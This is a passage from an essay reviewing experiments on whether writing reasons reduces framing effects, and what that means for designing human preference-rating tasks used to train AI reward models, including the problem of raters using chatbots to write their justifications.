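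In an experiment Takemura published in 1994, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. But in one published in 1993, 54% of those who gave reasons chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as gains, and 81% did when they were described as losses. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect, because most people preferred the risky option under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that any change in the percentage choosing an option is a framing effect, whether or not it crosses 50%. They are right, at least for training a reward model, because a move from 54% to 81% changes what the model learns even though the majority choice stays the same.

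The 1997 experiment by Sieck and Yates is the most informative about the timing of the writing. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults’ Medical Decision Making*, describes its three groups. One group wrote about why their choice was "the smart thing to do" before making it, another chose first but knew they would have to write about their choice afterwards, and the third wrote nothing. On the disease problem, the framing effect was clear in the groups that wrote afterwards or not at all, but not in the group that wrote first. On a second problem, about a scholarship, the effect persisted in all three groups.

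Participants who wrote first also had to spend 50 minutes contemplating the problem, so this result is weaker evidence for putting the writing first than it looks. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that so long a delay may have distracted people from the original wording. Preference for the sure option also still differed by 18 percentage points between the two wordings, and Sieck and Yates did not report whether this difference was statistically significant. Developers are unlikely to pay for 50 minutes of reflection per comparison, so the result has little practical value even if the writing caused all of the improvement.

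Stanovich and West wrote in 1998, as quoted by LeBoeuf and Shafir, that having to give a rationale "has already been demonstrated" to reduce framing effects. This was premature, because the evidence was two or three encouraging experiments on a handful of problems.

### A test on seven problems

LeBoeuf and Shafir's Study 1 used 365 undergraduates at Princeton University. Each student saw one version of a problem, as in the between-rater design, and gave reasons either for every problem or for none. Students in the justification group were asked which option they preferred and told to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice". The other students only ticked an option. The problems were part of an hour-long packet of unrelated tasks, and different packets contained different numbers of problems, so the sample varies by problem.

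All seven problems produced a framing effect, and all the effects were highly significant.

| Problem | Students | What the study measured | One frame | Other frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 234 | Chose the risky program | Lives saved: 28% | Deaths: 68% |
| Sure $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | 333 | Chose the gamble | Gains: 28% | Losses: 57% |
| Theatre ticket | 230 | Would buy a ticket after a $20 loss | Lost a ticket: 63% | Lost cash: 83% |
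| Election | 363 | Voted for Carl | Rival is the status quo: 39% | Carl is the status quo: 57% |
| Cancer treatment | 331 | Chose radiation over surgery | Survival rates: 27% | Mortality rates: 51% |
| Fall in real wages | 360 | Fairness on a four-point scale | Nominal pay cut: 2.35 | Nominal raise: 2.79 |
| Child allowance in the tax system | 173 | Support for giving the poor more (−1 to 1) | Surcharge: −0.90 | Benefit: +0.45 |

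Some of these problems change more than the wording. Losing a ticket differs slightly from losing cash, and the election problem changes which candidate represents the status quo. LeBoeuf and Shafir included them because they are prominent in framing research and because, under the standard theory of rational choice, the differences should hardly matter.

The researchers tested whether writing reasons changed the size of these effects by looking for interactions, meaning signs that the framing gap was larger in one group of students than in another. They also gave every student a questionnaire on "need for cognition", the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and divided the students at the median score. If more thought reduced framing effects, the gap should have been smaller among students who wrote reasons, students who scored high on the questionnaire, or students who did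 both.

Of 28 possible interactions, only one was significant. It appeared in the cancer problem, in the opposite direction from the prediction. Students who gave no reasons showed no significant framing effect there, while students who gave reasons showed a strong one. One significant result in 28 tests is about what chance would produce, so this is weak evidence that writing made the students more susceptible. (Seven of the 28 tests concern only justification and need for cognition, without the frame. Of the 21 that bear on framing, chance would still make about one significant.)

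The election problem came closest to showing another interaction. Writing reasons seemed to strengthen the frame's effect among students who scored low on need for cognition and to weaken it among those who scored high, but this fell just short of significance. Need for cognition itself made no difference to framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored each student on how often their answers went in the direction the frames predicted. The scores averaged 0.63, where 0.50 would mean no influence, and their correlation with need for cognition was 0.02.

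Carl got 40% of the vote among students who wrote reasons and 56% among those who didn't. Writing reasons therefore changed which candidate won but didn't reliably change how much votes depended on the frame. A developer who adds a reasons box to an existing task should expect a similar result, and should not mix the new ratings with the old ones as if both came from the same procedure.

A null result may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect. If students were divided evenly among the groups, the published figures imply that the study had about a 40% chance of detecting a halved framing gap in the disease problem, about 15% in the election problem, and about 98% in the tax problem, where the framing effect was very large. The study therefore makes it unlikely that writing brief reasons halves framing effects in general, but it can't rule out a reduction of a tenth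 or a fifth, or a larger one limited to certain problems.

LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that framing effects "emerge from sincere attitudes rather than careless processing". This is the second of the two views of the cause, that the frame shapes how people see a problem and they still see it that way after more thought. The results fit this view well, but they fit almost as well with the possibility that writing a brief rationale doesn't make people think much harder. LeBoeuf and Shafir reply that their instruction was virtually identical to others in the literature, including Miller and Fagley's. If so, anyone who counts Miller and Fagley's experiment as evidence that writing reasons reduces framing effects must also count LeBoeuf and Shafir's as evidence that it doesn't.

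### Reasons before choosing, and lists for and against

Most later trials clearly placed the writing before the choice. In *Framing effects in younger and older adults*, Kim, Goldstein and colleagues (2005) compared the two age groups on framed choices with and without a request for justification. Older adults were more susceptible to the frame when not asked for reasons, but the age difference disappeared when participants had to justify their choices. Thomas and Millar (2011) report in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults* that participants wrote their reasons before choosing. They cite the experiment as evidence that justification reduces framing in both age groups. The disappearance of the age difference does not establish this on its own, because two groups can have equally large framing effects.

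In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008), the psychologist Barry Edelstein and colleagues at West Virginia University had 102 undergraduates read three medical vignettes and choose between treatments. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Students who made no lists showed a framing effect in two of the three vignettes, while those who made lists showed no significant effect in either of those two.

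This result is the most encouraging for a designer because the procedure is inexpensive and easy to copy. But the experiment had few students. If they were spread evenly over two wordings and two procedures, each group had about 25 people, and a comparison that small would miss a real gap of 20 points about seven times in ten. The lists may have removed the framing effect or reduced it to a size that the experiment could seldom detect.

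Woodhead, supervised by Edelstein, repeated the procedure with 63 younger adults (average age 19) and 61 older adults (average age 77). Participants imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. They made this choice three times, each with the statistics in a different format: the total number of patients alive (or dead) by successive dates, the number surviving (or dying) within each interval, and life expectancy. Half of the participants read all three descriptions in terms of survival, and the rest read them in terms of mortality.

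Before each choice, people in the listing group answered five questions about the advantages and disadvantages of the two treatments and the information most relevant to their decision. The others answered questions of similar length about stress, dental hygiene or fitness. This is a better comparison than an empty screen, since both groups spend time and effort on writing and only one of them writes about the choice. (The comparison group also gave reasons for their treatment choices, but only after a research assistant had taken the scenarios away and recorded the answers.)

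Woodhead tested each group separately. Younger adults had significant framing effects in two formats when they did not make lists and in none when they did. Older adults had a significant effect in one format without lists and in two with them. The percentages in the table are more informative than these tests. They show the difference, in percentage points, between the share of people who chose surgery after reading survival figures and the share who chose it after reading mortality figures.

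| Age group and format | Gap without lists | Gap with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, cumulative figures | 38 | 22 |
| Younger, interval figures | 38 | 17 |
| Younger, life expectancy | 6 | 18 |
| Older, cumulative figures | −1 | 45 |
| Older, interval figures | 43 | 40 |
| Older, life expectancy | 23 | 17 |
| Average | 24 | 26 |

On average, the lists made almost no difference. In the two formats where younger adults were most susceptible, the gap shrank by roughly half but remained positive, and in the third format it grew. Among older adults, the gap for cumulative figures rose from zero to 45 points. Each percentage comes from only 13 to 16 people, so none of these changes is reliable by itself. For example, the fall from 38 to 22 points is compatible with a true change anywhere between a narrowing of about 60 points and a widening of about 30.

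People often misread such results by comparing the two significance tests instead of the two gaps. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Woodhead's thesis uses this comparison to describe the procedure as successful for younger adults. Almashat and colleagues base their conclusion on the same kind of comparison, as earlier writers did for much of the case they built on Miller and Fagley.

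Woodhead also gave each list one point for every reason that matched something in the materials, to see whether people with more relevant reasons were less susceptible to the frame. They were not, but the test could hardly have detected a difference. It counted people as influenced by the frame if they switched between surgery and radiation across the three scenarios, although each person saw all three in the same frame. Switching therefore reflects the change of statistical format, or indecision, and cannot identify the people whom the wording influenced.

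### Calculation instead of reasons

Two experiments by Thomas and Millar often appear alongside the justification studies, although their participants wrote no reasons. Each participant made hypothetical choices between sure and risky amounts of money, some worded as gains and others as losses. In one gain problem, a person who already had $150 could take a sure gain of $270 or a 90% chance of gaining $300. In the matching loss problem, the person started with $450 and could take a sure loss of $30 or a 10% chance of losing $300. In both problems, the sure option leaves the person with $420, and the gamble gives a 90% chance of ending with $450 and a 10% chance of ending with $150.

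In the first experiment, 120 younger and 120 older adults did an extra task after every four choices. Some multiplied dollar amounts by probabilities, and the others tried to remember the starting sums from the choices they had just made. In the second experiment, with 136 people from each age group, some participants were instructed to think "like a scientist" and use logic, and others to think like a gambler and follow their gut feelings.

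| Condition | Younger: gains | Younger: losses | Older: gains | Older: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task | 33% | 43% | 32% | 62% |
| Calculation task | 45% | 47% | 43% | 46% |
| "Gambler" instructions | 43% | 52% | 39% | 53% |
| "Scientist" instructions | 45% | 45% | 48% | 47% |

The figures are average shares of risky choices. The calculation task and the instruction to use logic practically eliminated the framing effect and added little time. People took 23 seconds per choice with the calculation task and 20 with the memory task. They took 22 seconds with the scientist instructions and 17 with the gambler instructions.

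These results are stronger than those for written reasons, but they apply more narrowly. Neither experiment had a group that simply made the choices. Trying to remember sums may have used up attention, as Thomas and Millar acknowledge, and the gambler instructions encouraged people to react without analysis. Some of the difference may therefore come from a comparison condition that increased framing effects. It was also unusually easy to work out that both options always had the same average payoff, and anyone who did so had no strong reason to prefer either. Such indifference would produce shares between 43% and 48%, but these are also close to what random clicking would produce. The experiments included no clearly better option that would distinguish the two.

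The whole literature on justification has the same limitation. In the disease problem, the sure program and the gamble save the same number of people on average, and the cancer problem involves a trade-off between short-term and long-term survival, so neither problem has a clearly better option. The experiments can therefore measure how much framing changes people's choices, but not how much a difference in merit does. Even if writing reasons clearly reduced the framing effect, it might have done so by making people less decided rather than more responsive to reasons.

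### What might explain the conflicting results

The timing of the writing may explain why the results differ. Sieck and Yates, Kim and colleagues, and Almashat and colleagues all had participants write before choosing, and all reported less framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked for a preference and a rationale in the same sentence, with the preference first, so many of their students probably chose and then explained. But accounts of the older work differ. Woodhead describes Miller and Fagley's participants as giving reasons before choosing, while LeBoeuf and Shafir treat that procedure as similar to their own. Woodhead's own trial also put the writing first, and the average gap did not shrink.

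The format could matter too, since a list requires points against the favoured option and a free rationale does not. If so, lists should have worked for older adults as well. They may not have because people can favour one side in a list without noticing. Kim, Healey and colleagues (2008), in *Age Differences in Choice Satisfaction*, asked younger and older adults to evaluate four products before choosing one, and the older adults listed more positive and fewer negative attributes than the younger ones. That study did not concern framing, but it shows that writing a list doesn't guarantee an even-handed search.

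Most of these experiments don't separate the effect of writing from the effect of thinking for longer. Sieck and Yates's successful group had 50 minutes for the problem, whereas LeBoeuf and Shafir's students completed a whole packet in an hour. In *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision*, Takemura studied time itself as a cause and found the usual reversal of preferences among participants who thought about the problem only briefly. A trial of written reasons therefore needs a comparison group that spends as long on the task, as Woodhead's did.

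Whether extra thought helps may depend on the kind of problem. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* reports two studies in which stronger involvement enlarged the framing effect for emotional choices, such as those about human lives, and reduced it for choices that people approached rationally. Thomas and Millar's bets have an answer that people can calculate, while LeBoeuf and Shafir's problems mostly call for a judgment about what matters. Rating AI outputs involves both kinds of problem. Framing is probably more troublesome when a rater judges whether a reply about a frightening diagnosis is helpful than when a rater checks a chatbot's arithmetic, because only the arithmetic has a fixed answer to reason towards.

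Small samples could produce this mixture of results without any of these explanations. Suppose writing reasons reduced framing gaps by a fifth everywhere. Trials with 15 or 25 people per group would sometimes find a significant framing effect in the comparison group and none in the writing group, and sometimes the reverse, by chance. Researchers who found the first pattern would report success. The largest trial, which also used the most problems, found no reduction and deserves more weight. Structured lists written before the verdict could still help a little, especially when the item contains facts that raters can work through. For a brief free rationale, the best estimate is that it does little or nothing to the framing gap.

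### Written reasons in annotation

Dataset builders have long collected raters' reasons, mainly for purposes other than reducing framing effects. Some ask raters to write a sentence or two, while others ask them to copy a passage from the text or highlight the words that support their verdict. These reasons are called rationales, and developers use them to check raters' work or as additional training material.

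In an influential 2016 test, Tyler McDonnell and colleagues had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge how relevant web pages were to a search topic, and required some of them to support each judgment with an excerpt from the page. Over about 10,000 judgments, the requirement made the labels more reliable, and workers with some experience of the task took almost no extra time. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an extended version of the work in 2020. The requirement helps because workers have to open the page and find a relevant passage to copy, so careless work takes about as much effort as honest work.

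Gains in accuracy like these are not evidence that framing effects have shrunk. Suppose raters approve of a sound answer 75% of the time in a survival wording and 65% in a death wording, and approve of a flawed answer 35% and 25% of the time. If we count approving the sound answer and rejecting the flawed one as correct, overall accuracy is 70%. Requiring a rationale might make raters more careful, raising approval of the sound answer to 85% and 75% and lowering approval of the flawed one to 25% and 15%. Accuracy would then be 80%, and the merit gap would have grown from 40 points to 60, a worthwhile improvement, but the framing gap would still be 10 points. Higher agreement among raters would not show that the framing gap had shrunk either.

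Another limitation of excerpts and highlights is that raters can only mark words that are in the text, and the text contains the frame. Someone who approves of the answer with the survival figure will highlight "85% survive", and the record will look like careful attention to evidence. A free-text box at least lets the rater mention the 15% who die.

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compared the reasons that different groups of people gave for their labels. The 744 annotators came from six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white), and each person labelled about ten items. Some items were sentences to label as positive, negative or neutral in tone, and others were multiple-choice common-sense questions. After choosing a label, annotators marked the words that supported it. For the common-sense questions, they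 were asked to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. On average, they marked around 30% of the words.

Earlier projects had usually given annotators the official label and asked them to justify it. Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators justify their own labels, because people are bad at explaining choices they didn't make. Even when all the groups chose the same label for an item, the groups marked somewhat different words as their reasons. The words that the study's 16 language models relied on matched those marked by older and white annotators better than those marked by the others.

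Everyone in this study marked words, so it cannot show whether marking improves labels, but it is relevant to how developers use the reasons they collect. If groups of people support the same verdict in different ways, a reviewer who discards verdicts with weak justifications will favour raters who argue as the reviewer does, and the final dataset may represent a narrower range of people than the developer recruited. It is safer to discard only verdicts whose reasons are empty, copied or about a different item.

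Jakobsen and colleagues also excluded neutral sentences from their data, since it is unclear which words would justify a neutral label. Ties in preference tasks raise the same problem. A rater who finds two answers equally good has nothing to point to, and may pick one because a preference is easier to explain. Designers of a rationale form should therefore accept "I found no important difference" as a complete reason, and run a pilot to check whether the share of ties falls when the form is introduced.

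Some recent preference datasets include raters' written reasons. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, released in 2024, includes human-written justifications for raters' choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with the stated purpose of making the preferences easier to interpret. A developer can read such reasons and count how many concern accuracy, tone, length or a particular turn of phrase. If raters often cite "the more hopeful answer" where both answers report the same survival rate, the developer has found a likely framing effect. The absence of such comments is only weak evidence against one, because raters may not be aware of what influenced them. To learn whether writing reasons reduced the effect, the developer would still need to test the same information in different frames and include a comparison group of raters who wrote nothing.

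A reasonable test would compare three groups of raters. One gives only verdicts, another first lists a strength and a weakness of each answer, and the third first spends about as long writing about something unrelated. All three rate the same framed pairs and the same sound and flawed answers. If the framing gap shrinks only among raters who make lists, and their merit gap does not shrink, then the content of the writing reduced the framing effect. If the framing gap shrinks equally in both writing groups, the extra time or the interruption is the more likely cause, and a simple delay would require less work from raters.

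### Reasons written by a chatbot

A written reason is only useful if the rater wrote it, and a text box is the easiest part of a rating task to hand over to a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers, and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. In a follow-up experiment, the estimate was around 30% for workers who were given no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero later surveyed participants on Prolific, another recruitment platform, and about a third admitted to using a language model for open-ended survey questions.

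None of these figures comes from a task that asked people to explain a rating. A one-line reason is less work than a summary, so fewer people may use a chatbot to write it, but raters who face hundreds of text boxes have more to gain from using one. Chatbots have also improved and become more widely used since 2023, so developers would be unwise to assume that the rate has fallen.

The harm from using a chatbot to write reasons depends on what the rater delegates to it. Some people choose an answer themselves and ask a chatbot to defend it. Their verdicts are no worse than they would have been without the text box, but the writing has not made them think, so the developer pays for explanations that don't improve the verdicts. Anyone who reads the reasons to find out what moved the raters will be reading the chatbot's arguments instead. Other raters may paste in both answers and adopt the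 chatbot's verdict along with its reasons. The dataset then contains a model's preferences labelled as human. This doesn't protect against framing, since the language models that Reiter and colleagues tested were more sensitive to the design of a labelling task than people were.

To detect text written by language models, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded keystrokes and pasting on the task page and used a classifier to estimate whether the finished text came from a model. Keystroke records are the more direct evidence, since a fluent paragraph that appears in a single paste was clearly written elsewhere. But some honest raters draft their text outside the task page or use a translation program, and a dishonest rater can retype a chatbot's answer.

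Classifiers that detect chatbot use make mistakes, which matter when raters' pay depends on the results. If 30 of 100 raters use a chatbot, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 27 users and three or four non-users, so more than a tenth of its flags will be wrong. If only 5 of the 100 use a chatbot, about half of the flags will be wrong. A flag is therefore a poor reason to refuse payment automatically, though it is a good reason to look at a rater's other work or ask them about a recent verdict.

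Reviewing reasons for quality can make the problem worse. The follow-up experiment found that text written with language models was good but unusually uniform, so a reviewer who rewards full, well-organised explanations may end up rewarding raters who have a model write them. It helps to ask instead for a short note that names a specific passage and one weakness of the preferred answer, which takes a few seconds to write, and to tell raters that fragments and spelling mistakes are fine. Highlighting removes most of the incentive to use a chatbot, but it brings back the problem that raters can mark only what the frame shows them.

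## How writing reasons can strengthen the bias

Raters who write their reasons entirely themselves may still write down little more than the frame suggested. Suppose a rater is judging an answer which reports that 85% of patients survive five years. The wording brings survival to mind first, so the first reasons the rater writes down favour the treatment. By the time the rater thinks of the patients who die, or notices that the answer leaves out the side effects, the written reasons already support approval, and rejecting the answer would mean contradicting them. A rater who reads that 15% die can go through the same steps in the other direction, so two raters who have both thought about the answer can defend opposite verdicts.

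Researchers have tested whether frames change the arguments people think of, and whether those arguments change their choices. It is harder to test whether writing the arguments down increases the frame's influence, and there is much less evidence on that.

### From frame to argument to choice

Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, applied query theory to the disease problem. According to this theory, people find more arguments for the option they consider first, because those arguments make it harder to think of any for the other option. The word "saved" makes the sure program attractive, so people who read about lives saved should start with arguments for that program. The word "die" makes it unattractive, so people who read about deaths should start with arguments for the gamble.

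Study 1 had 170 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each read one wording of the problem, with 720 people at risk instead of 600 to make the arithmetic harder. Before choosing, they typed every thought they had about the decision, one at a time, averaging about four. After choosing, they labelled each thought as an advantage or disadvantage of one of the programs, or as neither.

Of the people who read about lives saved, 71% chose the sure program, compared with 55% of those who read about deaths. On average, people who read about lives saved listed 1.18 more arguments for the sure program than for the gamble, compared with 0.41 more among those who read about deaths. The lives-saved group also tended to list arguments for the sure program earlier, although this difference narrowly missed significance.

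Wall and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate that roughly 60% of the frame's effect on choice passed through the arguments. Study 3, with 245 people, changed the disease to Ebola and the victims to children. It paired the gain wording with a photograph of a child recovering in hospital and the loss wording with one of a child's coffin. The framing gap was 30 points, and about half of it passed through the arguments.

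However, a mediation analysis can't establish whether the arguments or the preference came first. Someone who likes the sure program at first glance will list arguments for it, and those arguments will predict the choice even if they didn't cause it. Participants also labelled their thoughts after choosing, so the choice may have affected the labels.

Studies 2 and 4 are more informative because they controlled the order of the arguments. All 534 participants in Study 2 and all 576 in Study 4 had to list arguments for one program and then for the other. Some began with the program that the wording favours, and the rest began with the other. The table shows the framing gap in percentage points, with the last two columns calculated from the published regression coefficients.

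| Scenario | Arguments in any order | Favoured program first | Other program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (Studies 1 and 2) | 16 | 40 | 17 |
| Vivid (Studies 3 and 4) | 30 | 38 | 15 |

People who began with the other program showed less than half the framing gap of people who began with the favoured one. The order of arguments therefore influences choice, at least when an experimenter dictates it. Wall and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. People may take an instruction to begin with one program as a hint that it is the right choice, though Wall and colleagues doubt this, because people in related research ignored an imposed order that they didn't want to follow. An unnatural order may also make the task harder and leave people with weaker preferences, which would push their choices towards an even split. This second possibility would worry a designer more, because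 weaker preferences would also shrink the merit gap. The disease problem can't test for that, because neither program is better than the other.

In the plain scenario, people who listed arguments in any order (the first column) had about the same gap as those who began with the other program. So beginning with the favoured program seems to have widened the gap, rather than the reverse order narrowing it. The vivid scenario doesn't show this pattern, and the 16-point gap comes from a small sample and could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points. But if the widening is real, the common instruction to explain why the preferred answer is better is a bad one, because it makes every rater begin with the side that the wording already favours. None of the four studies had a group that chose without listing anything, so we can't tell whether listing arguments is better or worse than writing nothing.

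### When explaining makes judgment worse

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can worsen people's judgements comes from a study of taste, not framing. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with the ratings of trained experts. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their majors and 0.11 for those who analysed the jams. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons settle on poor criteria and then judge by them. For instance, a student might find it easy to write about how chunky a jam is, even if chunkiness had little to do with how much they enjoyed it.

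The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives several grounds for caution. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they wrote their reasons from memory. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. The students' ratings also matched their written reasons very well, perhaps because they expected the experimenters to check for consistency. A rater who has to fill in a reasons box has the same motive. Expert opinion is also a debatable standard for which jam a student likes, though it is a better one for whether a medical answer is sound.

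In a second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses. One group wrote reasons for or against taking them, another rated how each piece of information affected their interest, and a third only read. Wilson and Schooler report that the first two groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, which came from students who had already taken the courses. The group that rated every detail did worst, and the effect of writing reasons was weaker. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, the preferences of students who wrote reasons did not differ significantly from those of students who only read, but the students who wrote reasons were less likely to register for the highly rated courses. Wilson and Schooler suggest that considering many attributes makes the options seem more alike, which in a rating task would mean a smaller merit gap.

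*Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) reports an experiment that is closer to rating work, because students compared two short stories and scored how well they matched, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers, and the hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A good analogy has the same plot with different characters, such as a country that sells its computers to a hostile neighbour, which promises never to attack again. In a superficial match, the characters are similar but the events differ. An eagle gives away her feathers, and a sportsman then kills her with a bolt that carries them.

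Before scoring each pair, some students spent three minutes writing reasons for the score they were about to give. Others spent the time writing down what they remembered of the first story or doing a crossword. The first experiment had 72 students. The second had 128 and added a group that scored each pair immediately.

| Task before scoring | Same plot | Similar characters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
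| First experiment: crossword | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| First experiment: recall | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| First experiment: reasons | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Second experiment: none | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Second experiment: crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Second experiment: recall | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Second experiment: reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Students who wrote reasons gave higher scores overall, but the increase was mostly for superficial matches, so they distinguished good analogies from bad ones less well. This decline was small. It was not statistically significant in the first experiment, and in the second it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction.

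The written reasons help explain the result. In the first experiment, the average student noted 46 similarities and only 7 differences across twelve pairs. Most of the comparisons concerned single events, such as one character attacking another. Students compared whole plots much less often, and gave details in only a quarter of those comparisons. When they claimed that two stories shared a plot, they were wrong 42% of the time. Students who only recalled the first story also gave higher scores than the crossword group, so part of the increase probably came from reviewing the material rather than reasoning about it.

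### Explanation and confidence

Explaining why something might be true tends to make people more confident that it is. Sieck and colleagues cite several studies that found this. They also cite a 1991 review by Koehler, who suggested that people begin by assuming a claim is true and then check how well it fits the evidence. Sieck and colleagues' own results suggest that this check is too lenient because people write down what fits and leave out what doesn't. In 1995, Wilson and LaFleur asked people to analyse their reasons for acting or not acting in a certain way, and found that this made people's predictions of their own behaviour less accurate but more confident.

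Writing an explanation can also make a belief persist after the evidence for it is discredited. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which Anderson gave people data on firefighters and had some of them explain in writing why a taste for risk would make someone better, or worse, at the job. Anderson then revealed that the data were fictional. People who had written an explanation still tended to believe in a stronger relationship between taste for risk and job performance than people who had written nothing.

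Only one of these studies, the 1997 experiment by Sieck and Yates, varied the wording of equivalent options. It used the disease problem, and Sieck and colleagues list it among the studies where explanation raised confidence. But on that problem, students who wrote their reasons first also showed less of a framing effect, so their extra confidence may have been partly justified. The scholarship problem, where the framing effect persisted in every group, would be a better example of confidence without improvement.

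### Telling the harms apart

The claim that writing reasons "makes bias worse" could mean several things. The framing gap might grow, or it might stay the same while raters become surer of their verdicts. Or raters might give more weight to whatever is easy to put into words, which could harm the ratings even if the framing gap did not change.

Some direct evidence suggests that thinking can enlarge the framing gap, but it doesn't come from studies of written reasons. Igou and Bless (2004), in *More thought*, found the largest framing effects among people who spent longer on the decision because they had more time or more motivation. In the journal version, *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007), that motivation came from accountability. The effects grew only when people had to add information of their own to the scenario. Raters often have to do this, for example when an answer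 gives a survival rate but doesn't say what rate is usual. There is little evidence on writing itself beyond the result for the cancer problem in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, which may well have been chance.

Only a comparison group that writes no reasons can confirm that the gap between frames has grown, but the designer can look for signs of it earlier and with less effort in the reasons raters write. If raters write "most patients survive" under one wording and "15% die" under the other, and seldom mention the other outcome, they are reasoning from the frame. The designer can also check whether the side supported by each rater's first argument, and the number of arguments for each side, differ between frames. Repeated words alone are weak evidence, since a rater may quote the survival rate because it is the most relevant fact in the answer.

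Writing brief reasons will most likely leave raters equally biased but more confident, although this conclusion combines separate lines of research. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that framing effects stayed about as large when people wrote a short rationale, and other experiments found that explaining raises confidence. Extra confidence does no direct harm if the reward model learns only from which answer each rater chose, but it can do harm if the developer gives confident verdicts more weight. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the survival wording, half of the raters on each side call their choice "much better", and the developer counts those verdicts twice. The survival wording's weighted share is still 60%. If writing reasons leads three quarters of those who prefer the survival wording to say "much better", and changes nothing on the other side, that share rises to 64% even though no rater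 has changed their choice.

The sign to look for is that raters become more confident but no more consistent when they judge the same items again. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "much better" verdicts more often than their "slightly better" ones, so stated confidence partly indicated how repeatable a verdict was. If a reasons box leads raters to say "much better" more often but overall agreement stays the same, agreement on "much better" verdicts will fall towards the overall rate, and the label will be a weaker sign that a verdict is repeatable.

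The shift towards easily expressed considerations is the best-supported effect of writing reasons, but the jam and analogy experiments that support it measured something closer to a merit gap and did not test framing. It is a reasonable extrapolation that the same shift would strengthen framing effects, because "85% survive" is easy to copy into a box, while explaining why an answer is wrong for the person who asked takes effort. To test for the shift, a designer can plant some flaws that are easy to name, such as a wrong dose, and others that are harder to describe, such as accurate advice that doesn't suit the patient's circumstances. If writing reasons makes raters better at catching the wrong dose and worse at catching the unsuitable advice, the average merit gap may not change, so the designer should report results for the two kinds of flaw separately.

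### Asking for reasons on both sides

An obvious remedy is to have raters argue for both sides before giving a verdict. In Anderson's firefighter experiment, people who went on to explain the opposite relationship became less biased, though they still leaned towards their first explanation. Litchfield and Fan also cite Hirt and Markman's research on sports predictions, in which any plausible alternative was enough to weaken people's attachment to the outcome they had explained first.

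In Litchfield and Fan's own experiments, a manager at a burger chain complained that employees were stealing food, and participants had to say what was going wrong without a list of answers to choose from. The first experiment divided 204 psychology students into three groups. One group gave a single explanation. Another gave one, imagined it was incorrect, and then gave another. The third had to produce two good explanations from the start. The second experiment repeated this with 219 business students and much more background material.

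Students who gave two explanations were less willing to act without further information, although the effect was modest. They also produced better second explanations than the other students, as expected, since most of the others gave none and scored zero. Neither procedure made people less confident in their first explanation. Asking for two explanations at once increased confidence in the second, and in the first experiment those students wanted to ask fewer questions than students who gave them one after the other. Litchfield and Fan suggest that people with two good explanations may feel they already know enough. They did not vary the framing, and they say their results do not directly show better final judgments.

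A weak argument for the other side may be worse than none. Litchfield and Fan cite 2002 research by Craig McKenzie and others on legal arguments, in which a weak second case left people's confidence in a strong first case unchanged or even increased it. A rater who lists "slightly long" as the only fault of the preferred answer may feel they have given the other side enough consideration. The form should ask for the strongest point against the preferred answer and let raters say they found none, so they don't have to invent one.

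Wall and colleagues' second and fourth studies are the most relevant to framing, because every participant argued for both programs before choosing. The framing gap still ranged from 15 to 40 points, depending on which program they argued for first. Fixing the order for everyone or assigning it at random would give a gap close to the average of the two orders, which was 29 points in the plain scenario and 26 in the vivid one. People who listed their thoughts in any order had gaps of 16 and 30 points in those scenarios, so there is no sign that two-sided arguments help unless they begin with the side the frame disfavours.

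In ordinary rating work, the designer seldom knows which side that is. The designer could instead ask raters to make the best case for the answer they are inclined to reject, then the best case for the other, and only then give a verdict. If the frame has influenced their inclination, this order works against that influence. But Wall and colleagues' participants did not have to identify a preference before they started writing, and doing so might make raters more attached to their preference.

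Asking raters to defend the answer they are inclined to reject before they defend the other could also backfire when that answer really is worse, because explaining a claim tends to make people believe it more. The designer should therefore compare this order with the opposite one and with no writing, and include some pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. If raters who defend the rejected answer first show a smaller framing gap but also choose the flawed answer more often, the procedure has only made them less certain.

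## Making raters answerable to a reviewer

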